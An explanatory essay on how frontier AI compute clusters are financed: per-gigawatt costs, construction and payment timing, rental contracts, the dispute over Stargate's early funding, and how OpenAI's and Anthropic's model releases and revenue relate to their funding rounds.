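# How funding for frontier AI compute clusters depends on future model releases and future fundraising

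## What a frontier compute cluster costs and when the bills fall due

A compute cluster is a large set of AI chips, in one data center or several linked ones, that work together to train or run AI models. Its size is usually measured in electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. By March 2026 the largest cluster had reached about one gigawatt, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*. That is the output of a typical nuclear power plant. The main users are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

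A one-gigawatt cluster costs tens of billions of dollars, and few labs can pay that out of profits. So companies announce clusters and start building them before anyone has raised the money to finish. They count on investors to supply the rest after the next models bring in revenue and impress those investors. In early 2025, skeptics said that only the first phase of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, was funded. Judging a claim like that requires knowing how much a cluster costs and when each payment is due.

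### Who builds, who owns and who pays

A site developer finds land with access to power, obtains the permits and puts up the building. A chipmaker such as Nvidia supplies the computing hardware in racks, which are cabinets that each hold dozens of chips. A cloud company installs the racks and rents out the computing, usually with the AI lab as its tenant. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), own data centers and can pay for much of the construction from profits, while smaller ones such as CoreWeave have to borrow.

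The basic forms of funding are equity, debt and leases. Equity is money that shareholders invest in exchange for part ownership. It has no repayment date, and if the venture fails, shareholders are paid only after everyone else with a claim. Debt is money that the borrower must repay with interest on fixed dates, whether or not the project goes well. A lease is a contract to use something that another company owns, for a set fee over a set term.

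One project can spread these roles over many companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research organization that tracks AI hardware, describes a buildout for Anthropic across five sites. At each site, a company that exists only for that project owns the building. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings from these owners, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Another single-purpose company borrows from banks, insurers and credit funds to buy racks of Google's TPU chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Google and the chip designer Broadcom promise to cover part of the loss if payments stop. Anthropic owns neither the buildings nor the chips in this arrangement, although it had announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure.

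### The price of one gigawatt

Capital expenditure on a data center covers buildings, chips and power equipment, but not running costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates it at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and construction labor. In autumn 2025, analysts at the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia's estimate was $50 billion to $60 billion.

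Part of the gap comes from whether a gigawatt refers to server power or to a site's total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch finds that total power is typically about 1.3 times server power, so its own figure drops to roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Bernstein's figure also seems to be per gigawatt of total power. Its cost of $5.9 million per rack implies about 5,900 racks per gigawatt. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an early 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a current rack at 120 to 140 kilowatts, so those racks would draw only 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts. Per gigawatt of server power, Bernstein's $35 billion becomes about $45 billion, very close to Epoch's figure on the same basis.

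The rest of the gap comes from the chips, which cost more per gigawatt with each generation. NVIDIA puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at about $18 billion with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with the later Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, put the total cost of a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site's 3,557 racks, at roughly $9.1 million each, would account for $32 billion of that.

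Dylan Patel puts the cost higher in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026. He says the customary $40 billion to $50 billion covers only servers and networking, and that buildings and power plants are extra. This is consistent with Nvidia's $40 billion but not with Epoch's estimate, which includes the building. If Patel is right about the newest chips, a gigawatt of them costs well over $50 billion including the building. An on-site gas plant would add comparatively little, about $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion per gigawatt at the $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt quoted in the earlier interview.

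The financing for the Anthropic buildout provides a check that does not depend on a cost model. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for buildings with room for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, that is about $45 billion per gigawatt. The building figure excludes the developers' own money, so the total may be somewhat higher. Still, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is a fair working number for 2025 and 2026, though the newest Nvidia sites cost more.

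Most of this money buys computing equipment. Bank of America estimates the equipment's share at about 80 percent of capital expenditure and expects 84 percent for Vera Rubin sites; Phillips-Robins and colleagues use these figures. Epoch's estimate is nearer 70 percent, and Bernstein's figures work out to just under 60 percent.

### One site, several headlines

Total cost of ownership adds power, staff, maintenance and financing to the purchase price, and spreads the purchase over the equipment's useful life. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler's one-gigawatt site in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year. To turn a purchase into a yearly cost, Epoch multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor, the fraction that must be recovered each year to repay the investment with a return. For a discount rate r and a life of n years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch uses 0.24 for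 servers and networking, which go out of date within a few years, and 0.13 for buildings. The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

In a 2024 interview Patel gave a rough split of ownership cost: 80 percent for the chips, 10 percent for the data center and 10 percent for power. That was for the H100, a Hopper chip. Newer figures bear out the first number better than the other two. Epoch's factors, applied to its $30 billion and $14 billion, give $7.2 billion a year for hardware and $1.8 billion for the site. Electricity follows from Epoch's other inputs:

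1 GW × 1.14 (overhead) × 0.71 (average use) × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour ≈ $0.6 billion a year

Leaving aside staff, maintenance and taxes, the split is then about 75 percent hardware, 19 percent site and 6 percent power. The sum, $9.6 billion, is higher than Epoch's $8.5 billion because the purchase prices differ. Bernstein and Foxconn both put the electricity bill at $1.3 billion. Bernstein assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that runs at full power all year, which would raise power's share to about 13 percent. The old split still works as a rule of thumb, but it probably understates the building's share.

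News reports can therefore describe the same gigawatt as a $44 billion project, a $30 billion project (if the gigawatt is total power) or a cost of $8.5 billion a year. If a lab rents it for five years, they can also describe it as a contract worth $50 billion or more. All of these figures are correct, but adding them together would be a mistake. A lab's rental contract and the cloud company's spending to fulfill it are largely the same money, since the rent pays for the chips.

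### Land and power first, chips last

Work on a cluster has to start early because power equipment is slow to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large electrical transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and up to five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Hyperscalers' budgets reflect these waits. Patel says that much of Google's $180 billion budget for 2026 goes to deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, buildings for 2027, and down payments on power contracts. The chips, which are the most expensive part, usually come at the end of construction and earn nothing until the building has power.

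Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100-megawatt site in the United States takes 18 months from approval to first operation if it has its own power supply, or 30 months if it waits for the grid, and then another year to reach full capacity. Epoch AI found that larger sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. In tracking construction, Epoch AI assumes that a site begins operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

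The example site has one gigawatt of server power, costs $44 billion, and follows the 18-month schedule with a one-year ramp. Another company owns the gas plant and sells the site its electricity. The totals come from Epoch, but the division between quarters is illustrative.

| Quarter | Work under way | Site and building ($bn) | Chips and networking ($bn) | Total so far ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
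| Before approval | Land, permits, power contract, transformer deposits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Clearing and foundations | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | First buildings go up | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | Electrical and cooling equipment arrives | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | More buildings start | 2.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | First roof finished, interior work begins | 2.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | First racks arrive, first operation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
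| 7 | Second group of buildings opens | 1.5 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | Ramp continues | 1.5 | 7.0 | 28.5 |
| 9 | Ramp continues | 1.0 | 7.0 | 36.5 |
| 10 | Full gigawatt | 0.5 | 7.0 | 44.0 |

After fifteen months of building, the owner has spent 17 percent of the total cost, rising to 28 percent when the first servers go live. More than 70 percent falls due in the following year, so a new model or funding round could still change the plan before most of the money is spent.

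Stopping costs least before construction begins, when the owner has paid for land, permits and deposits. The owner may recover some of that money, since other builders want the same things; Patel describes buyers who order turbines to resell them. The next good time to stop is the end of quarter 5, when the owner has spent $7.5 billion and holds a site with power and a nearly finished building, which another tenant may want. Spending grows quickly from quarter 6, but the owner can still fill the finished buildings, rent them out and leave the others unbuilt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene in Texas, reduced its plans for another Texas campus, Goodnight, from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

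The owner can use these exits only if it has not signed a binding order for the chips. Such an order commits it to the $30 billion at signing, perhaps a year or more before it pays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect longer contracts with chip designers to fix more delivery dates in advance, which could leave chips in warehouses while a delayed site waits for power. Lenders prefer to pay as the hardware arrives. Epoch AI expects lenders in the Anthropic buildout to release the chip money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.

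Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million over its life, or 5.5 percent of its value. That estimate is probably too high for a site with a long-term tenant, because they assume revenue of nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. That is about $24 billion per gigawatt a year, roughly twice what long rental contracts bring in.

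### Renting instead of owning

A lab that rents pays little or nothing toward construction and starts paying when the capacity is ready, but it commits to paying for years. According to Patel, the vast majority of OpenAI's computing is on five-year deals. He put the rent at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt a year in early 2026, and at $10 billion to $15 billion by August. A rent of $10 billion leaves the owner a margin of about 15 percent, using Epoch's figure of $8.5 billion for the cost of ownership. Patel's 2024 figures for the H100 were similar, at about $1.70 an hour to own, including the cost of capital, and $1.90 to $2.00 to rent on the better deals. Five years of rent at $10 billion a year total $50 billion per gigawatt, which is more than the site cost to build, and the owner keeps a building with perhaps ten or fifteen years of use left.

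Those prices are for customers who commit early. SpaceX built capacity before finding a tenant, and in 2026 it sold some to Anthropic and Google at rates that Patel estimates at $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt a year. Patel still expects most computing to rent for less than $20 billion per gigawatt a year through 2027, because few companies can afford to build before they have a customer. Builders usually need a signed contract before lenders will finance them. A lab therefore commits to paying rent before the data center is built, and often before it has the revenue to pay.

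Patel estimates that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts of capacity and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both would end the year above 5. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, 5 gigawatts cost $50 billion to $75 billion annually. Anthropic pays less than that in cash because Patel's count includes capacity on which Amazon runs Anthropic's models and shares the revenue.

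## The claim that only Stargate's first phase had money behind it

OpenAI had far too little money for bills of that size when it announced Stargate with the Japanese investment group SoftBank in January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centers for OpenAI, and would start spending $100 billion of this immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an AI investment fund owned by the state of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Construction had begun in Texas, but the partners were still finalizing the "definitive agreements", or binding contracts.

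The next day Elon Musk, who ran a competing lab and was suing OpenAI, wrote that the investors "don't actually have the money" and that "SoftBank has well under $10B secured". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "Wrong, as you surely know" and invited Musk to visit the first site. Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025) reports the full exchange.

Altman's reply did not really answer Musk, who was talking about SoftBank's money. SoftBank was not paying for the construction in Texas, so a visitor who saw it would have learned nothing about SoftBank's finances. Data Center Dynamics identified the site as probably Oracle's existing project at Abilene, which Oracle leases from the developer Crusoe.

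### How the partners meant to split the cost

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit about $15 billion at first and seek the rest from existing investors and lenders, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025). Gizmodo's *Report Claims Trump’s $500 Billion AI Project ‘Stargate’ Is Designed to Benefit One Company* quotes two of the newspaper's anonymous sources. One said the partners had not worked out the structure or financing and "don't have the money committed". The other said there was "a real intent to do this" but few details.

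The Information reported a higher figure, saying Altman had told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would put in $19 billion each and that OpenAI would own 40 percent of the venture. Accounts of that report differ on how much Oracle and MGX would contribute. Data Center Dynamics gives $7 billion for the two combined, while Fortune gives about $7 billion each. The 40 percent stake does not settle which account is right, since $19 billion would be 42 percent of the equity under the first and 37 percent under the second.

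On these figures, the four shareholders would supply $45 billion to $52 billion of the first $100 billion. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reports that some of the first $100 billion would be debt, which SoftBank had to raise, and that the other $400 billion would come from a mix of current investors, new investors and lenders. So even if all four shareholders paid in full, about half of the first $100 billion and all of the other $400 billion still had to be raised.

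Two days after the announcement, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, judged that Musk and Altman were both partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the cluster but the cluster was being built. They concluded that "only the first phase is certain", meaning a portion of the first $100 billion. Dylan Patel has also used "phase one" for the whole Abilene site, which is much larger than the part that had money behind it, so "first section" is a clearer name for that part.

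### What the $100 billion consisted of

In *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, from February 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Patel whether Altman had the money for Stargate. Patel said Oracle had already been building the first section at Abilene for a year. Oracle had tried to rent the capacity to Musk, who found the schedule too slow and built in Memphis instead. OpenAI then signed a deal for the first section with Oracle alone, before the joint venture existed.

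The first section would hold 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips. Patel put the servers at $5 billion to $6 billion and the building at about $1 billion more, and said Oracle was paying. Running costs would bring the total to about $10 billion. The purchase price looks right. In 2024 Patel estimated that 500,000 GB200s would draw about a gigawatt, so 100,000 would draw about 0.2 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's rough figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, they would cost about $6 billion.

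The full Abilene site would take in 2.2 gigawatts and use about 1.8. Filling it with GB200s and later Nvidia chips would require roughly $50 billion of servers. Patel thinks OpenAI's $100 billion figure was the site's total cost of ownership, which adds buildings, power, maintenance and other operating costs to the servers. About half of the total was capital expenditure, and OpenAI would cover much of the total over several years by paying rent to the joint venture.

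The even split probably understates capital spending, because Patel first gives $50 billion as the cost of the servers and then uses the same figure for all capital spending, which leaves nothing for the buildings. If the 1.8 gigawatts is server power, then at Epoch's prices the computing hardware would cost $54 billion and the site another $25 billion. Capital spending would then be closer to $80 billion, and the partners would have needed correspondingly more money before opening.

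The first section's cost of ownership was about a tenth of the $100 billion. Patel agreed that everything after those 100,000 chips was "up in the air". He could see how the partners had arrived at $100 billion but had no explanation for the $500 billion.

### What each partner had

OpenAI was supposed to put $19 billion into the venture and then rent the chips from it. In the transcript, Patel says OpenAI had "46 billion" from its latest funding round and $4 billion of debt, but the first number is evidently a transcription error. OpenAI's *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* (2024) gives $6.6 billion for the round and $4 billion for a credit line it had not yet used, a little over $10 billion in all. That left OpenAI more than $8 billion short of its share, even if none of that money went to covering its losses.

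Patel gave Fridman inconsistent accounts of whether OpenAI had to pay. He said that it was legally obligated to contribute the $19 billion, but also that nothing had been finalized. The partners' remark about unfinished agreements supports the second statement.

SoftBank might have covered OpenAI's shortfall as well as its own share. News reports said it was considering investing $25 billion in OpenAI, and Patel pointed out that OpenAI's $19 billion could come from that money. The two largest contributions to Stargate would then both depend on SoftBank, which would need up to $44 billion. Patel said SoftBank did not have even $25 billion in cash and would have to sell some of its shares in Arm, the chip designer.

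SoftBank's reported cash position seems to contradict this, probably because it included unused credit. Its chief financial officer put the position at 5 trillion yen in February 2025, or about $32 billion at the year-end exchange rate, according to SoftBank Group (2025). On its earnings call, SoftBank Group attributed part of the quarter's increase to a higher limit on a loan secured by Arm shares, and SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Nine-Month Period Ended December 31, 2024* (2025) lists the additional $5 billion as undrawn. The company had another undrawn credit line of about $5.5 billion. If the cash position includes both, actual cash was about $21 billion and Patel was right.

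Cash is only part of what an investment company can spend, since it can also borrow against its holdings. SoftBank's holdings were worth 29.3 trillion yen after subtracting net debt, or about $185 billion. Its loan-to-value ratio, which is net debt divided by the value of the holdings, was 12.9 percent, and its policy was to stay below 25 percent in normal times. Those figures imply holdings of about 33.6 trillion yen and net debt of about 4.3 trillion. If SoftBank spent x trillion yen of cash or new loans on investments that kept their value, the ratio would become:

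(4.3 + x) / (33.6 + x)

This reaches 25 percent when x is about 5.4, or $34 billion. Arm's shares recovered early in 2025, and at the higher asset value that SoftBank gave in February, the limit is about $44 billion. SoftBank could therefore just about have paid for both its own stake in Stargate and the investment in OpenAI. Doing so would have used up all the room its policy allowed, so selling Arm shares was the more comfortable option.

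SoftBank never planned to pay for the whole program itself. Its chief financial officer said that it would bring in outside funding "on a project-by-project basis", and told the earnings call that the company would not raise the tens of trillions of yen by itself. Each site would have its own shareholders and layers of debt, with the safest layer repaid first. Mobile World Live reported that SoftBank was still looking to set up this financing. Under such a plan, nobody raises money for a later site until that site is ready to be financed, so the lack of money for later sites in January 2025 was to be expected.

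Oracle was in the best position. Patel thought it could contribute tens of billions of dollars, but he stressed that anything beyond the first section was voluntary and that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, could pull out. The Wall Street Journal put Oracle's cash and securities at about $11 billion, according to Fortune. In March Oracle reported $20.7 billion of operating cash flow over the previous twelve months and $5.8 billion of free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending. On those figures, Oracle could afford the first section but would have had to borrow to contribute tens of billions more.

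Oracle's contracts also support the claim. Its chief executive said in March that the company was looking forward to signing its first Stargate contract, and Ellison said that its $130 billion of contracted future revenue did not include one, Data Center Dynamics reported. But Oracle also named OpenAI among the customers with which it had signed cloud agreements. These statements fit Patel's account of an earlier deal for the first section, with nothing yet signed under the Stargate name.

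**MGX** had the least visible finances. Patel said the fund technically had $1.5 trillion to invest in AI, but he did not know how real that money was. Its reported contribution of $7 billion or less would be small for a fund close to that size, but it was unclear whether MGX had agreed to pay it, since Patel said the fund had signed nothing.

### The same gap a year earlier

Patel had said much the same in 2024, before Stargate existed. When his interviewer mentioned the sites already planned for AI clusters, Patel answered, "The money's not there." He said OpenAI would have to raise $50 billion to $100 billion to pay for the clusters planned for 2025, and he expected it to do so by early that year. The funding round OpenAI announced in October 2024 raised $6.6 billion.

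Builders could go ahead in 2024 because Microsoft had signed deals with data center owners and smaller cloud companies and accepted the risk that OpenAI would be unable to pay. Patel estimated that Microsoft was spending $50 billion to $80 billion a year directly, plus about $20 billion through companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave and $10 billion through data center partners. He thought Microsoft could afford this for another year even if OpenAI disappointed.

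Stargate had no such backer. Microsoft was a technology partner but not an initial shareholder. Axios reported that Microsoft had stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier and kept only a right of first refusal when OpenAI wanted capacity elsewhere. Much of the risk therefore passed from a company that could pay out of profits to a group whose two largest contributors still had to raise their part of the money. This made Patel's remark about missing money more serious in 2025 than in 2024, though he was just as confident that things would work out. "I believe the money will come," he told Fridman, because he expected OpenAI to release better models and use them to raise more.

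### Three meanings of "the money does not exist"

Someone who said in early 2025 that Stargate's money did not exist could have meant that it was not in the bank, that nobody was obliged to provide it, or that nobody could raise it. Musk's two posts mixed these meanings. Having the money means having cash, while "secured" can refer to cash or contracts. Many readers would have taken the posts together as a prediction that the project would fail.

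OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle did not have the $500 billion for Stargate on hand. Together they had perhaps $40 billion to $50 billion in cash and securities, much of which they needed for other purposes. This would not have covered even the servers at Abilene. Musk's figure for SoftBank was too low if he meant all the company's cash, but it may have been correct for the cash set aside for Stargate, an amount SoftBank did not publish.

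Missing cash is weak evidence that a data center won't get built, because most of the cost can fall due after the first servers go live. But it does cast doubt on the promise to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". According to Patel, only Oracle's $6 billion to $7 billion was actually under way.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that nobody was bound to provide money beyond the first section, which Oracle was building under its earlier deal with OpenAI. The partners had not finished their agreements, a source close to the deal told the Financial Times that the money was uncommitted, and seven weeks later Oracle still had no Stargate contract. Patel and his colleagues were right that only the first section had secured money, if "secured" means cash in hand or funds that someone must legally provide without further conditions.

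Nothing known in early 2025 ruled out raising the money. SoftBank had assets to sell or borrow against, and Oracle had a profitable business, so the shareholders' part of the first $100 billion looked achievable. The outside debt was less certain because no lender had publicly agreed to provide it. The remaining $400 billion was more than twice the net value of everything SoftBank owned, and nobody could say then whether investors would supply it. By the end of that year, SoftBank had completed a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, with part of the money coming from other investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

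## How a new model is turned into money for the next cluster

Patel based his belief that the money would come on a sequence he had described in his 2024 interview. A lab trains a model on one cluster and shows it to investors. If the model impresses them, they expect the lab to earn more and will pay more for its shares. The lab then sells them new shares in a funding round and uses the money to order or rent the next cluster, before the new model has earned much.

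The sums are large because training needs a whole cluster, even if only for a few months. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so three months of training there costs about $2 billion, but someone has to spend $44 billion before training on the full gigawatt can start. The chips can later serve customers or run experiments, so the rest of the money is not lost, but recovering it takes years.

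### Revenue arrives after the next order

Patel used OpenAI to illustrate the timing. OpenAI and Microsoft paid for a roughly $10 billion cluster in 2023 and early 2024. They would train a model on it in mid-2024, release the model at the end of the year and earn revenue from it in 2025 and 2026. Meanwhile, they would have to order the next clusters. When Patel said "Revenue doesn't matter," he meant that revenue in 2025 had to justify the spending of 2023 and should not be expected to cover the much larger bills of 2025.

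Patel's evidence was GPT-4, which by his estimate cost about $500 million to train and had brought in billions of dollars of recurring revenue. He expected OpenAI to be earning at most about $5 billion a year when it showed investors GPT-5. He expected those investors to foresee tens of billions in revenue and supply the $50 billion to $100 billion he thought OpenAI needed. He said OpenAI was already talking to government investment funds and a Canadian pension fund, and planned either to release the next model or to show it to them privately. He thought even a misleading demonstration might be enough to raise the money.

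Jon Y, who runs the semiconductor video channel Asianometry, disagreed in the same conversation. GPT-5 had not yet been released, and he thought it was late. If it failed to impress people, he said, "this is all void." He also doubted that anyone could extrapolate from three points, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their interviewer added that each generation seemed to need about a hundred times the investment of the last, so revenue would have to grow exponentially too.

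The two guests disagreed less than they seemed to. Patel agreed with Jon Y that the spending couldn't last "unless there's money coming in somewhere," but they differed over how long investors would fund it on expectations alone. Patel thought it could be several years, because the heads of the big technology companies were more afraid of investing too little than too much.

### How much outside money each cluster needs

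A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, gives the point at which a lab can stop relying on investors. Suppose each cluster costs g times as much as the last. Suppose also that each dollar spent on the last cluster has returned k dollars of cash, after running costs, by the time the next bill is due. If the last cluster cost C, then:

outside money needed = gC − kC = (g − k) × C

With a last cluster of $10 billion and g = 3, the next cluster costs $30 billion and the one after that $90 billion.

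| Cash returned per dollar (k) | Earnings available for the next cluster ($bn) | Outside money for the next cluster ($bn) | Outside money for the one after ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1.5, each cluster has made a 50 percent profit by the time the lab has to pay for the next one, yet the lab still has to raise three times as much outside money each time. It stops needing outside money only when k is at least as large as g, which it can achieve by earning more or growing more slowly. For example, a lab with k = 1.5 could fund each new cluster itself if each cost only 1.5 times as much as the last.

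k quantifies Patel's revenue lag by counting only the cash that arrives before the next bill, so it can be low even for a good investment. A cluster that will eventually return three times its cost may have returned only half its cost when the lab has to order the next one.

Slower chip generations give a lab's revenue more time to grow before the next cluster. Nvidia's Rubin chips followed Blackwell by roughly a year and a half. If a lab earns $12 billion a year and its revenue triples annually, its annual revenue will be $36 billion after one year and about $62 billion after eighteen months. Investors willing to supply 2.5 times annual revenue would put in $90 billion after one year or about $156 billion after eighteen months. Waiting helps only if growth continues, and it also delays the lab's next model.

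Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of k for a lab that rents its compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025 the company had revenue of $1.16 billion, computing costs of $2.33 billion and an operating loss of $2.14 billion. The revenue left after other expenses covered less than a tenth of the computing costs. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion, computing costs were $8.95 billion and the operating loss was $0.7 billion, so the revenue left after other expenses covered about nine-tenths. Anthropic did better in cash terms, probably because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts its cash flow for that half-year at plus $3.9 billion, which makes k about 1.4.

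Anthropic's computing bill in that half-year was about 1.8 times the bill for the half-year before. If the next bill grew as fast, the formula implies that Anthropic would need only about $3 billion of outside money, and it had just raised $65 billion. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Much of this is because Anthropic rents its chips, which the owners had paid for. If Anthropic had bought them, C would be the purchase price and k would be far lower. The money it holds is mostly for rent that is not yet due under its contracts.

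### What came before each round

If investors respond to models, as Patel argued, funding rounds should follow impressive releases. The table lists each large round with a recent release, the lab's valuation (the price investors put on the whole company) and its run rate (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year). Release dates through the end of 2025 come from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a study of bond markets. Where no run rate is available for the month of the round, the table gives the nearest figure with its date.

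| Round | Lab | Recent release | Run rate ($bn) | Raised ($bn) | Valuation ($bn) | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview (Sept) | 5.5 (Dec) | 6.6 | 157 | 29 |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb) | 2 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 31 |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb) | 5.5 (Dec 2024) | 40 | 300 | 55 |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug) | 5 | 13 | 183 | 37 |
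| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Updates since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | 9 (Dec 2025) | 30 | 380 | 42 |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 24 | 122 | 852 | 36 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | None named in the announcement | 47 | 65 | 965 | 21 |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 (Sept) | 50 | 11 so far | 1,250 | 25 |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 81 (stock market listing) | about 1,500 | 22 |

The ratios are rough, especially where the run rate is a few months old. OpenAI's run rate in spring 2025 was probably higher than its December figure, so the ratio of 55 for that round is probably too high. The two labs may also calculate run rates differently.

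#### GPT-5 as a test

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many users found it only a modest improvement, and after some complained about losing an older model, GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back within days. If OpenAI's fundraising had depended entirely on GPT-5 impressing users, the company should then have struggled to raise money.

By then OpenAI had already raised nearly as much as the low end of Patel's forecast. Its spring 2025 round was $40 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI seeks $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Its October 2024 round added $6.6 billion, at about double the valuation of that February (Fortune, 2024), for a total of $46.6 billion. Patel was nearly right about the amount but wrong about what would persuade investors, who agreed to both rounds before GPT-5 was released.

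OpenAI's valuation kept rising after it released GPT-5. In early September, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) put the valuation in recent sales of existing shares at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the spring. But such sales pay current shareholders and bring the company no money for clusters. Talks about one such sale had begun in August, according to *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (Asianet Newsable, 2025), so buyers may have settled on a price before they knew how people would receive GPT-5.

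The next large round closed on March 31, 2026, nearly eight months and several models later. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of "committed capital" at a valuation of $852 billion, and cited revenue of $2 billion a month and the recent launch of GPT-5.4. It described a "flywheel" in which more computing leads to better models, then better products, then revenue that pays for more computing. That description omits investors, who had just promised about five times OpenAI's annual revenue.

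Most of the money came from investors who had reasons beyond the quality of GPT-5.4. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, some of it conditional, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, which together make up 90 percent of the round. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing to OpenAI, and SoftBank already had a large stake to protect. Still, one underwhelming model, GPT-5, did not stop OpenAI from raising money. A run of them might, but GPT-5's case doesn't show whether it would, because OpenAI had better models and much more revenue by the time of the next round.

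#### Anthropic's rounds and its revenue

Anthropic's record fits the simpler explanation that investors paid for revenue. Its revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025) reports that it reached $2 billion at the end of March and $3 billion at the end of May, with programming as a main source of demand. By August it was $5 billion. Weber and Renbarger report that Anthropic had planned to raise $5 billion that summer but took $13 billion because investor demand was so strong.

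Anthropic's run rate then rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 With the SEC* (2026). During those months the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and then $65 billion at $965 billion. Anthropic's announcement of the larger round (2026) mentions its programming tool Claude Code and rising use by businesses, but names no new model. About $15 billion of that round came from hyperscalers that had promised it earlier. Four days after the announcement, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

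Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate rose more than ninefold and its valuation a little over fivefold. The ratio of valuation to run rate therefore fell from 37 to 21. Revenue growth is more than enough to explain the higher valuation, even if investors did not become more excited about future models.

Models still matter because they bring in revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 147 percent to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but only 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to model quality, since users disliked several new Claude models while OpenAI's improved. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of learning some financial details,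 according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion. The Associated Press valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, which implies about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The shares later fell below the offer price and then climbed to 45 percent above it.

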